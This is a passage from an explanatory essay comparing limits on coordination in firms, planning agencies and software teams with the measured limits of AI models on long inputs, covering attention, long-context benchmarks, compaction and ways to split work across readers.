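These trends fit the theory, but other changes in the same period may also have contributed. Travel and communication became cheaper, which made teams easier to run, and in 1984 Congress relaxed the rules for naming joint inventors on American patents. Jones's theory also depends on a limit to how much a person can learn in a career. An AI model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so this reason for working in teams should apply less to AI.

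The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a better test. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some branches of mathematics, but much of their work was little known abroad until it became available around 1990. Mathematicians elsewhere then suddenly had more to learn in those branches than in others. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) found that team sizes then grew faster in the branches where the Soviets had been strong, and that researchers there became more specialised. Easier communication can't easily explain this, because it reached every branch. Emigration might explain part of it, since Soviet mathematicians who moved abroad added possible collaborators as well as knowledge.

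## Observations of chief executives, companies and state planners

### A chief executive's week

The head of a large company can't cope with growing knowledge by learning a narrower field, as an inventor can, because the job covers every department. *How CEOs Manage Time*, by Porter and Nohria, describes how 27 chief executives spent their time at companies with average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. For 13 weeks, each executive's assistant recorded what the executive was doing in every 15-minute period, day and night.

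The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average. Their 37 weekly meetings took up 72 per cent of that time, and they spent the other 28 per cent, or 17.5 hours, alone. Only about three of those hours alone came in stretches of two hours or more. If the head of the company with 10,000 employees spent all 17.5 hours reading at 240 words a minute, that would cover 252,000 words a week. The staff write 100 million, so the chief executive would see about one word in 400.

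Most of what these executives learned about their companies must have come from other managers. They spent 70 per cent of their time with people inside the company, but only 6 per cent of that, or about two and a half hours a week, with ordinary employees. They spent 3 per cent of their working time with customers. Porter and Nohria say that finding out what is really going on is a major challenge of the job, and they conclude that a chief executive can't make or even approve most decisions.

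The diaries support this only indirectly, because they show that the executives' hours were full but not which decisions would have improved with more time. All 27 executives had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so they may not be typical. Their habits also varied widely, with one spending 10 per cent of the working week alone and another 48 per cent.

### Leaders and managers

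For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Bandiera, Prat and colleagues telephoned 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries, or their assistants, every day for a week. The firms had a median of 300 employees. The executives worked an average of 50 hours that week and spent 70 per cent of that time dealing with other people, in person, by phone or by email. Travel and preparation took up most of the rest.

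Bandiera and colleagues compared the diaries using a machine-learning method that groups activities which tend to occur together, and they set it to find two patterns. Executives who fit the first pattern, whom they call "managers", tour factories and meet production staff or suppliers one at a time. Those who fit the second, whom they call "leaders", bring together several people from different departments, mostly at the top of the firm. They scored each executive from 0 (a pure manager) to 1 (a pure leader). The average was 0.36, and most executives mixed the two styles. Allowing for more than two patterns did not explain the firms' performance any better.

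Executives of larger firms behaved more like leaders. The chief executive of a firm with ten times as many employees was estimated to score about 0.13 higher. We would expect this from the models of hierarchy, since the head of a small firm can talk to the production staff directly, while the head of a large one mostly has to coordinate people who know more about each part.

Firms whose chief executive scored one standard deviation higher had about 7 per cent more sales, after allowing for workforce and capital. A firm's performance before an appointment did not predict how the new chief executive would behave, and productivity rose only gradually, over about three years, after a leader arrived. This suggests that the link isn't simply due to better firms attracting leaders. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that 17 per cent of firms had the wrong type of chief executive for their needs, and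 they don't conclude that every firm needs a leader. They also warn that the style may go with traits they couldn't observe, such as charisma. So the way a chief executive coordinates probably matters, but the study doesn't show how large a firm one person can coordinate.

Garicano's model, in which managers answer the questions their subordinates can't, does not describe this work very well. Only 4 per cent of the executives' time went on emergencies. In the larger companies that Porter and Nohria studied, executives spent 36 per cent of their time reacting to events and 43 per cent on plans they had set themselves. Some hard questions no doubt came up in planned meetings too, but much of a chief executive's job is deciding what other people should work on, which the model leaves out.

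### More people at the top table

In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Rajan and Wulf examined data on about 300 large American companies from 1986 to 1998. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four to seven, while the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter.

In later research with Maria Guadalupe and Hongyi Li, Wulf found that about three quarters of the growth in top teams came from heads of functions, such as finance, law or marketing, rather than heads of divisions. A finance director watches one subject across the whole company, which the chief executive would otherwise have to do. Having more people report to the chief executive can therefore mean that the company has divided the top job more finely, rather than that chief executives have become able to follow more.

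### Layers in growing firms

The theory of knowledge hierarchies predicts that when a firm grows by adding a level of management, everyone below the new top manager can know less, because that manager deals with the rarest problems. It also predicts that the people already at a firm have to know more if it grows without adding a level.

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg tested this in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (2015), using records that cover most of French manufacturing from 2002 to 2007. They sorted employees into up to four layers (production and clerical workers, supervisors, senior staff, and directors) and used wages to measure knowledge.

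| Layers in the firm | Average hours worked per year, all staff | Average value added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,656 | €201,000 |
| 2 | 15,706 | €401,000 |
| 3 | 80,488 | €2.8 million |
| 4 | 211,098 | €8.9 million |

When firms added a layer of management, average wages fell in every layer they already had, whereas wages rose in every layer when firms grew without adding one. The averages could fall without anyone taking a pay cut because the firms that added layers hired less experienced people. This is good evidence for the theory, since few people would have predicted it otherwise. But part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since firms that add layers tend to be growing fast and may have to hire inexperienced people to fill many jobs quickly.

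According to the theory, each layer of a firm should be smaller than the one below it, but this held throughout in only 56.5 per cent of the firms with four layers.

American public companies appear to have many more layers. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, inferred the ranks in 3,128 of them from how about seven million people moved between jobs, as shown in their online CVs. The median company had eight layers and the average was 9.5, with more in larger companies. If each layer were a level of reporting, a company with eight layers and the median workforce of 710 would have only two or three people under each manager. Some of the layers are probably career steps instead, since a junior and a senior engineer hold different ranks but may have the same boss.

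Ewens and Giroud also found that the average number of layers fell between 2016 and 2023. Only 18 per cent of the companies changed their number of layers, and three quarters of the changes were increases, so the fall probably came mostly from changes in which companies were in the sample rather than from companies cutting out managers. Companies that advertised more AI jobs tended to lose layers, as the theory predicts when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

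### Looking things up and asking the boss

Computers can let subordinates decide more by making information easier to find, but they can also shift decisions to superiors by making messages easier to send. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) illustrate both effects with nurses and ambassadors in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. A nurse with a good medical database can treat patients who once needed a doctor. An ambassador used to decide matters of war and peace because letters home took too long, but now the ministry can decide and send instructions.

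They looked for the same effects in American and European factories. Where plant managers had software that brought together data on orders, stocks and production, they made more decisions without head office. Where production workers had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, they made more decisions without the plant manager, who could then supervise more people. Where factories had internal computer networks, which make it easier to ask someone else, both groups had less freedom to make decisions.

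Well-run firms might both buy better software and delegate more. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German home of the leading business-software company, because nearer firms were more likely to have such software for reasons unrelated to how they were run. They also used differences in telecommunications costs between countries. Both checks strengthened the results, although a firm's location could affect its organisation in other ways.

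Faster communication had no clear effect on the number of people a manager supervised. Garicano's model explains why. In the earlier example, a manager could serve 100 workers who solved 90 per cent of their problems themselves. Suppose a faster network halves the time per question, but workers ask more readily and solve only 80 per cent themselves. The manager can still serve only 100. If better software for the workers instead raises the share they solve from 90 to 95 per cent, the manager can serve 200.

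### Nvidia's sixty direct reports

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, seems to exceed the usual limits on how many people one executive can manage directly. Shibu (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Never Has One-on-One Meetings*, puts the number of people reporting to him at 60. McLaughlin, in *CEO Jensen Huang Runs Nvidia With a Strong Hand*, gives about 40, and TipRanks' *Nvidia (NVDA) Reshapes Leadership Team as AI Expansion Speeds Up* cites an internal chart from 2025 that showed a drop from 55 to 36. Even the lowest figure is several times the averages that Rajan and Wulf found.

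Huang manages this partly by avoiding individual meetings. An hour a week with each of 60 people would take 60 hours, almost the whole working week of the executives in Porter and Nohria's study. A one-hour meeting with all 60 takes only one hour of Huang's time, but also an hour of each of theirs. According to Shibu, Huang wants everyone to have the same information and to solve problems in the open. The arrangement uses less of the chief executive's attention and more of everyone else's, which makes sense if the people at the top are experienced enough to need little personal guidance.

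Huang also checks the work of employees far below him. A manager at Nvidia told McLaughlin that Huang reviews what sales staff plan to say even to fairly small potential customers. Tae Kim writes in *The Nvidia Way* (2024) that employees email lists of the five most important things they are working on or noticing, and that Huang reads about a hundred of these emails a day. This is a sensible way to catch problems that show in a single message, and it gives people a reason to be careful, but it is a poor way to find connections between messages. If 10,000 employees each sent one email a day and Huang read a hundred at random, his chance of seeing both of two related messages would be about one in 10,000.

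Nvidia's chief executive has an unusually wide span of control, but the company still divides its labour. It had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025, so each of 60 executives would have about 600 people below them on average. Nvidia is also only one company, so its great success cannot show that its chief executive's habits were the cause.

### Balancing the Soviet economy

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, tried to direct far more than any company. Its main tool was the material balance, a sheet for one product, such as steel, with all the sources on one side (production, imports and stocks) and all the uses on the other (industry, construction, households, exports and reserves). In simplified form, a year's plan took shape like this:

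1. The political leadership set priorities, and Gosplan drafted targets for the main products.
2. Ministries and factories replied with the materials they would need to meet the targets.
3. Gosplan added up the requests for each product and compared them with the expected supply.
4. Where the two sides differed, planners changed the targets or the allocations until they matched.

The fourth step was the hardest, because every change affected other balances. More steel takes more coal, and more coal takes more mining machinery, which takes more steel. Suppose the leadership wants an extra 100 million roubles' worth of machinery, and making any product uses up other goods worth half its value. The suppliers then have to produce another 50 million, their suppliers 25 million, and so on, for a total of 200 million. Planners who stop after two rounds have provided for only 175 million, and factories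 somewhere in the chain will run short.

Gosplan did its calculations by hand for much of its history and seldom had time to follow a change through many rounds of adjustment. Herbert Levine, an American economist who studied Soviet supply planning in the 1950s, found that planners usually tried to avoid setting off such chains. They told factories to use less material per unit of output, or cut supplies to low-priority users, such as makers of consumer goods. These measures protected steel and weapons production at the expense of other industries.

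The planners also had to group many products under single entries. In *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), the economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products at about 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of shoe separately. The plans contained about 48,000 entries, so an average entry covered 250 products. The planning itself had to be divided too. Gosplan drew up only about 2,000 balances, roughly one for every 6,000 products, and left the rest to the state supply committee and the ministries.

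A faster computer would still need data on how much of each product goes into every other. For 12 million products, a complete table would have 144 trillion entries. Nearly all of them would be zero (shoes, for example, contain no ball bearings), but someone would have to find the rest and keep them up to date.

### Overload or bad incentives?

Accounts of Soviet planning often treat two kinds of failure as one. Factories made window glass too thick when planners set targets in tonnes, and too thin when they set them in square metres. Khrushchev complained that chandeliers were needlessly heavy because their targets were also set by weight.

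Bad incentives led the manager to make glass that customers didn't want, since the bonus depended on the target and customers couldn't go elsewhere. The target was so crude because the planners were overloaded, and no central office could specify every thickness for every building. Each problem can occur without the other. If everyone were honest, the glass factory would ask its customers what they needed, and most of the absurd products would disappear, but the shortages caused by unfinished balancing would remain because lying didn't cause them. An economy with only one product would have no trouble balancing its plan, but its factory managers could still understate what they could make, as in the example of the tractors.

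The two problems also made each other worse. Planners who lacked time to study each factory often set its target by adding a few per cent to last year's output. This saved a lot of work but gave managers another reason to hide what their factories could do.

The United States in the Second World War is a better test, because its planners changed how much they decided while the firms stayed largely the same. In 1942 the War Production Board asked thousands of companies to list the metals they needed, and its officials could not keep up with the forms. The Board then adopted the Controlled Materials Plan, under which it allocated only steel, copper and aluminium. It gave quantities of each to large users such as the Army and Navy, which divided them among their contractors. Most historians think this worked much better. Companies had reasons to exaggerate their needs under both schemes, so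 the improvement suggests that overload was a serious problem in itself. But some of the improvement may have come from the Board's growing experience and from American production, which was already rising fast.

### Adding programmers to a late project

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's new family of computers. More than a thousand people worked on it at its peak, and it was late and over budget. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law.

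Adding people to a task creates extra work. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the work. Larger groups also need more communication. If everyone has to coordinate separately with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links between them. Ten people have 45 links, and a thousand have 499,500.

Brooks gives the example of three programmers who have four months to do 12 person-months of work. After two months they have finished only a quarter of it, so nine person-months remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months for a team of five at the end of that month. On these figures alone, the team would finish about four and a half months after the start, which is late but sooner than the five months the original three would have needed. The newcomers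 delay the project only if dividing the work again and talking to more people takes more than three person-months.

Brooks thought such costs were likely, but called his law an outrageous oversimplification. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects on a computer. In their simulations, adding people to a late project always increased its cost but did not always delay it further.

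The count of links also applies only if every pair needs to talk. In a strict hierarchy, where everyone except the head has one boss, a thousand people need only 999 links. But with ten people under each manager, a message between two programmers in different branches may have to go up three levels and down three. If each of the six handovers preserved 90 per cent of the meaning, as in the earlier example of control loss, about 53 per cent would arrive.

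Brooks preferred to reduce the number of people who had to agree. Following a proposal by his colleague Harlan Mills, he suggested teams of ten in which one very able programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program while the others test it, build tools and handle the paperwork. On a project with 200 people, only the 20 surgeons would have to agree on the design, which reduces the possible links between pairs of people from 19,900 to 190. This is a strong argument for giving the central design to a few excellent minds, though they still need a lot of help.

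Brooks wanted every programmer on OS/360 to see all the technical documents. Within six months each copy of the project workbook was about five feet thick, and about 150 changed pages arrived every day, so keeping it up to date took a noticeable part of everyone's working time. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should instead see only what they needed to use each other's parts, with the inner workings hidden. Brooks at first dismissed this as a recipe for disaster, but in the 1995 edition of the book he wrote that "Parnas was right". Parnas's method spares programmers most of the reading, but someone has to decide beforehand which details the others will need.

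## Experiments on how well one AI model uses a long input

The programmers on OS/360 could not keep up with 150 changed pages a day. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* estimates that a window of a million tokens holds about 1,500 pages, all of which a model can take in with one request. But the model may not use all of that text well.

### How a model looks back over its text

Nearly all large language models rely on attention, the method that Vaswani and colleagues made famous in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers. The query describes what information would help to interpret the token, the key describes what the token has to offer others, and the value contains that information. With all the queries, keys and values stacked in tables Q, K and V, attention computes

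softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

1. QKᵀ multiplies each token's query by the keys of the earlier tokens (and its own), which gives a score for every pair. A high score means a good match.
2. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each list, stops longer lists from producing extreme scores.
3. Softmax turns one token's scores into weights that add up to 1. It exaggerates differences, since adding 1 to a score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7.
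4. Multiplying by V adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

In the sentence "the part failed its tests, so we sent it back", most of the attention weight for "it" should fall on "part". A model repeats this calculation in dozens of layers, each with many separate sets of queries and keys.

The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so n tokens require about n²/2 comparisons. Ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons, and a million tokens require about 500 billion for each set of queries. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length, so total computation at first grows more slowly than the number of comparisons.

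A single window holding the 27 million tokens that the company with 10,000 employees writes each day would need about 365 trillion comparisons per set. Splitting the text among 27 separate windows reduces this to 13.5 trillion, or 96 per cent fewer, but a message from Leeds is then never compared with one from Osaka in another window.

A longer input can also reduce the share of attention that the relevant token gets. Suppose that token scores 10 and all the others score 0. It gets 96 per cent of the weight among 1,000 others, 18 per cent among 100,000, and only 2 per cent among a million. To keep its share, its score would have to rise by about 2.3 each time the length grew tenfold. Trained models can learn to produce score gaps larger than 10, so this is a difficulty rather than a fixed limit. The difficulty is greater when many tokens matter, as in counting the messages that mention a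 delay, because those tokens have to share the weight.

Several designs reduce the computation that attention requires. Some layers of some models limit each token's attention to the few thousand tokens before it. DeepSeek's V3.2, from 2025, uses a quick, rough score to pick 2,048 earlier tokens and applies full attention only to those. Linear attention replaces the growing tables of keys and values with a fixed-size store, which the model updates as it reads. The computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the store must eventually lose detail.

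Many developers therefore mix linear and full attention, which can work well. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that Qwen3-Next, which uses this mixture, beat larger models that use only full attention at a long adding task. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the 80-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 11 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, while the 11 models tested at both lengths lost 24 on average. The models also differ in their training, so the mixture may not explain all of the difference.

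### Facts lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models questions along with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76 per cent correctly when that document came first, 63 per cent when it came last and 54 per cent when it was in the middle, which was slightly worse than the 56 per cent it scored with no documents.

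*RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's effective context with 13 tasks, such as finding several planted facts, following a chain of variables and listing the most common words. Effective context is the longest input on which the model still reaches the pass mark of 85.6 per cent. GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens and an effective context of 64,000. Only about half the models passed at 32,000 tokens, although their developers claimed that all of them could handle at least that much.

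A model can pass some of these tests by matching words in the question with the same words in the text. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut in *NoLiMa*. For example, they asked which character had been to Dresden when the text said only that Yuki lived next to the Semper Opera House. At 32,000 tokens, most models scored less than half what they had on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99 to 70 per cent.

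*Context Rot* (2025), by Hong and colleagues at the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Accuracy fell as the input grew longer, even when the task was only to copy out a list of words. The models also answered questions about a user's past conversations better when given only the 300 or so relevant tokens than when given the whole history of about 113,000. This is good evidence that a worker can benefit from having less to read, provided that someone else has found the relevant part.

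### What current models can find

The best models now have little trouble finding a single stated fact. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes the RULER test as largely saturated for these models, meaning that their scores are too close to full marks to tell them apart.

A harder version of the task is to find one item among several that are nearly the same, such as the third of eight poems on one subject in a long conversation. According to R&D World, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3 per cent on a test of this kind at a million tokens in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent a few months later.

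Some models still make the least use of evidence near the middle of a text. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, two large Chinese models, at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

### Joining many parts of the input

Running a company depends more on combining facts than on finding one. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models on two skills that require combining facts. State tracking means following a long series of changes to work out how things stand at the end. In one task, a model reads a list of swaps among cups on 100 tables and must say where the balls on one table ended up. In another, it reads some program files and months of changes to them, then writes out a few lines from the final version. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from that player's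 earlier games.

The scores below are in standard deviations above or below the average for all 30 models across six lengths.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
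| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple guessing | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

All five models were almost equally good at tracking short series of changes, and all became much worse on long ones. At 512,000 tokens, they still found single facts almost perfectly, but in the cup task and two similar ones they often did no better than guessing. The decline in pattern learning was smaller but more surprising, because a longer input contains more examples to learn from.

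These results probably understate what an agent could do. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code, and limited the models that reason in writing to about 16,000 extra tokens for that reasoning. An agent that could run a ten-line program would solve the cup task perfectly at any length. Ruling out code is reasonable because a short program can't do much real work, such as following a negotiation through a year of email.

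In other tests too, models found it harder to combine information than to find it. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, accuracy on questions that draw on several documents fell faster than any other measure. Qwen3 Coder's accuracy on these questions dropped from 93 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 61 per cent at 200,000. Length isn't the only cause of difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. The models tested included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easiest versions, but scores collapsed as the questions got harder.

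A model therefore has no single effective context length. *ATLAS* (2026) recommends distinguishing how much text a model accepts, which operations it can perform on that text, and how quickly its performance on each operation declines as the text gets longer.

### Better use of the same window

Models have recently become much better at some of these operations without getting larger windows. In GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, the input is a long list of links between points in a network. For one kind of question, the model has to find every point that links directly to a given one. For another, it has to find the points a certain number of links away, so it must use the results of one search as the starting points for the next. Anthropic's scores, as jc-aiwiki and Agentpedia report them, are out of 100 and are lower when the model misses points or lists wrong ones.

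| Model | Several links away, 256,000 tokens | Several links away, 1 million tokens | Direct links, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 40.3 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

All three models have windows of a million tokens, but the score on the harder question nearly doubled between the first and the last. A more capable model can make much better use of the same window, which complicates the claim that greater ability doesn't remove the need to divide work.

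Scores also differ between companies' models. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, which covers a version of this test with inputs above 128,000 tokens, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 45 per cent, although both accept about a million tokens.

### Errors over many steps

Long work is difficult for another reason, even when there is little to read. If a worker gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, 1,000 steps all succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is

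H = ln s ÷ ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues stress the encouraging side of this formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent makes a job ten times as long feasible, though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps. A worker with 99.9 per cent accuracy who notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten does as well as one with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

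To measure this, they gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

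Accuracy per step also fell as the job went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Large models were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse the more mistakes the history contained. This may be because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a series of wrong answers can plausibly continue with another. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Removing old turns from the window helped the other models, which is a reason to start a new agent without the earlier history.

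When models could reason at length and received all the words at once, the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time was:

- 2,176 words for GPT-5
- 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet
- 384 for Grok 4
- 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro

If accuracy per step was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. It estimated that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, succeeded half the time on tasks of more than ten hours, though with a wide margin of error. By the formula, a model that handles tasks five times as long at the same success rate makes about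 a fifth as many uncorrected mistakes per step.

The main long-context test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Some of the programs are large, such as the database SQLite. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 per cent of the hidden checks, in runs that sometimes filled the whole million-token window. The job takes many steps, but the agent can run its version beside the original and correct the differences, whereas an agent writing a company's strategy cannot check its work this way.

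### What compaction loses

When a job's history no longer fits in the context window, the agent compacts it into a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats the summary as a message from a writer who has seen the whole history to a reader who has seen only the message. The writer has to finish the message before anyone knows what the reader will be asked. Computer scientists have long studied how short such a message can be, and they call this minimum length one-way communication complexity. The paper proves that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length, so older results about messages also apply to compaction.

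Suppose an agent writes a summary of which 1,000 software packages a company uses, out of a million existing packages. Someone may later ask whether any of them is on a new list of unsafe packages. For the answer to be correct every time, the summary needs at least 10,000 bits, half the space needed to list the 1,000 packages by number. This minimum applies however intelligent the writer and reader are. A much shorter summary is possible only if some questions will never come up or some wrong answers are acceptable.

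Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the window, about 500,000 tokens, and told the model that it would later have to say whether a given address had been on the list. The model was wrong 2 per cent of the time with the full list still in its window, and 50 to 56 per cent of the time after compaction, which is no better than chance. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long and mostly described the kinds of addresses on the list. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for storing compactly which items are in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time.

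An arbitrary list is close to the worst case for a summary. It is easier to predict what will matter in a programmer's history, where the decision to fix a bug on line 42 matters more than the text of an old error message. More capable models may also be better at judging what to keep. Anthropic reports that keeping notes in files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This is the company's own claim about one game, but it is consistent with the idea that taking good notes requires skill.

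Even when the full history is saved, the agent consults it only if something prompts it to. Making a fresh summary for every question is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes at least 26 minutes. Most agents therefore continue from the old summary and later summarise that too, which can only lose more information.

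The theorem also applies to divided work, though Tirmazi and colleagues do not discuss this. If a subagent can send only one report, that report has the same minimum length as a compaction, because both are written before the questions are known. The bound no longer applies if the lead agent can send questions back, so two-way communication may help a team more than longer reports.

### Do growing windows remove the limit?

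At the end of 2026, the leading models still have context windows of about a million tokens, the size that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached in February 2024. Until then, windows had doubled about every five months, starting from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens in 2020. If that growth had continued, they would have reached 27 million tokens in early 2026, and one model might eventually have been able to read everything that a company writes. Larger windows are possible, and Meta advertised ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. But full attention over 27 times as much text takes 729 times as many comparisons, which may be one reason why the leading developers stopped enlarging them.

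Over the same period, effective context grew while the windows did not. GPT-4 passed RULER's tests up to 64,000 tokens, whereas the models in *LEAPS* found facts almost perfectly at 512,000. Effective context is now nearly as long as the window for finding facts, but it is still shorter for tasks that join many parts of the input. If we apply RULER's pass mark to the harder GraphWalks question, both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 pass at 256,000 tokens and fail at a million.

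Much of the text that once needed a team of readers now fits in one window. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is about 555,000 words, so a window of that size holds nearly all of *War and Peace*, or everything one employee of the imaginary company writes in a year. It probably also holds the code of a medium-sized program or the contracts in an ordinary business sale. It can hold one day's writing from about 280 employees, so a small firm could give a single model all its daily correspondence, but the imaginary company, with 10,000 employees, would still have to split its own.

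A larger window also helps an agent that can keep notes elsewhere. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, using the same files and the same means of saving progress. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The result supports giving a single agent a larger window, but the gain was modest for a fivefold increase, and the comparison did not include a team given the same extra tokens.

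## Methods for processing more text than one model can read, and how they test

Suppose a government asks the public about a new railway and receives 50,000 submissions of 400 tokens each. That is 20 million tokens, enough to fill a leading model's context window twenty times. Reading everything once with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $160 at the prices used earlier, which is affordable, but combining the results is difficult.

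The difficulty depends on the question. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, classify questions by how fast the number of necessary checks grows as the collection grows. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, but finding every contradiction can take 4,950, one for each pair. For the 50,000 submissions, the same tasks can take up to 50,000 and about 1.25 billion checks.

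They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on 22 tasks. As the collections grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks that need only one pass, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks that mostly require comparing documents. A larger model would score higher, but the number of comparisons would grow by the same amount.

### Retrieval

The cheapest method is to read almost nothing:

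1. A program splits the text into passages and builds an index.
2. It ranks the passages by how well they match a question. It can count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The model reads the best few passages, then answers or searches again.

Once the index exists, answering a question may use only a few thousand tokens, however large the collection is. But the model never receives passages that don't resemble the query, and ten good results don't show whether the collection contains ten more or ten thousand.

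Retrieval works well when a few documents contain the answer. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave GPT-5 questions that required facts from several of 1,000 documents. The documents totalled six to eleven million tokens, and GPT-5 could hold only 272,000 at once. An agent with a keyword search engine answered 51 per cent correctly. An agent that kept the text in memory and wrote its own programs to search it answered 88 per cent correctly, without help from any other copy of the model. This is evidence against the need for a team when the task is to find something.

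Suppose ten of the 50,000 submissions mention bats roosting in a disused tunnel on the route. A search for bats will probably find all ten, but an official who has never heard of the bats has no reason to search for them, and a broad query such as "what are people worried about?" works poorly.

### Factored cognition

The idea of dividing the thinking as well as the searching comes partly from AI safety research. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on how to supervise AI systems, described an imaginary person who answers a question with the help of copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. Christiano wanted to know whether the group could judge work that no single member could follow. The non-profit laboratory Ought called the general idea factored cognition and tested it on people.

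In Ought's relay experiments, programmers took turns at a puzzle. Each worked for about ten minutes, then left code and notes for a stranger who had not seen the problem. Some chains reached a solution, so people can continue reasoning they did not begin. But each newcomer had to spend part of the ten minutes working out what the last person was attempting. The trials were also too informal to show how a relay compares with one programmer who works continuously.

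In 2020, Ought reported a later experiment on short arguments about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some invalid arguments, because at least one step looked implausible. However, participants often disagreed about the same step, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

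OpenAI applied a similar idea to AI in 2021, when it trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books piece by piece. People who had read the books rated 5 per cent of the summaries six out of seven, about the average score for a summary written by a person, and another 15 per cent five out of seven.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI's method is a form of map-reduce, which takes its name from a system that Google engineers described in 2004 for processing data on many computers. Applied to text, it works like this:

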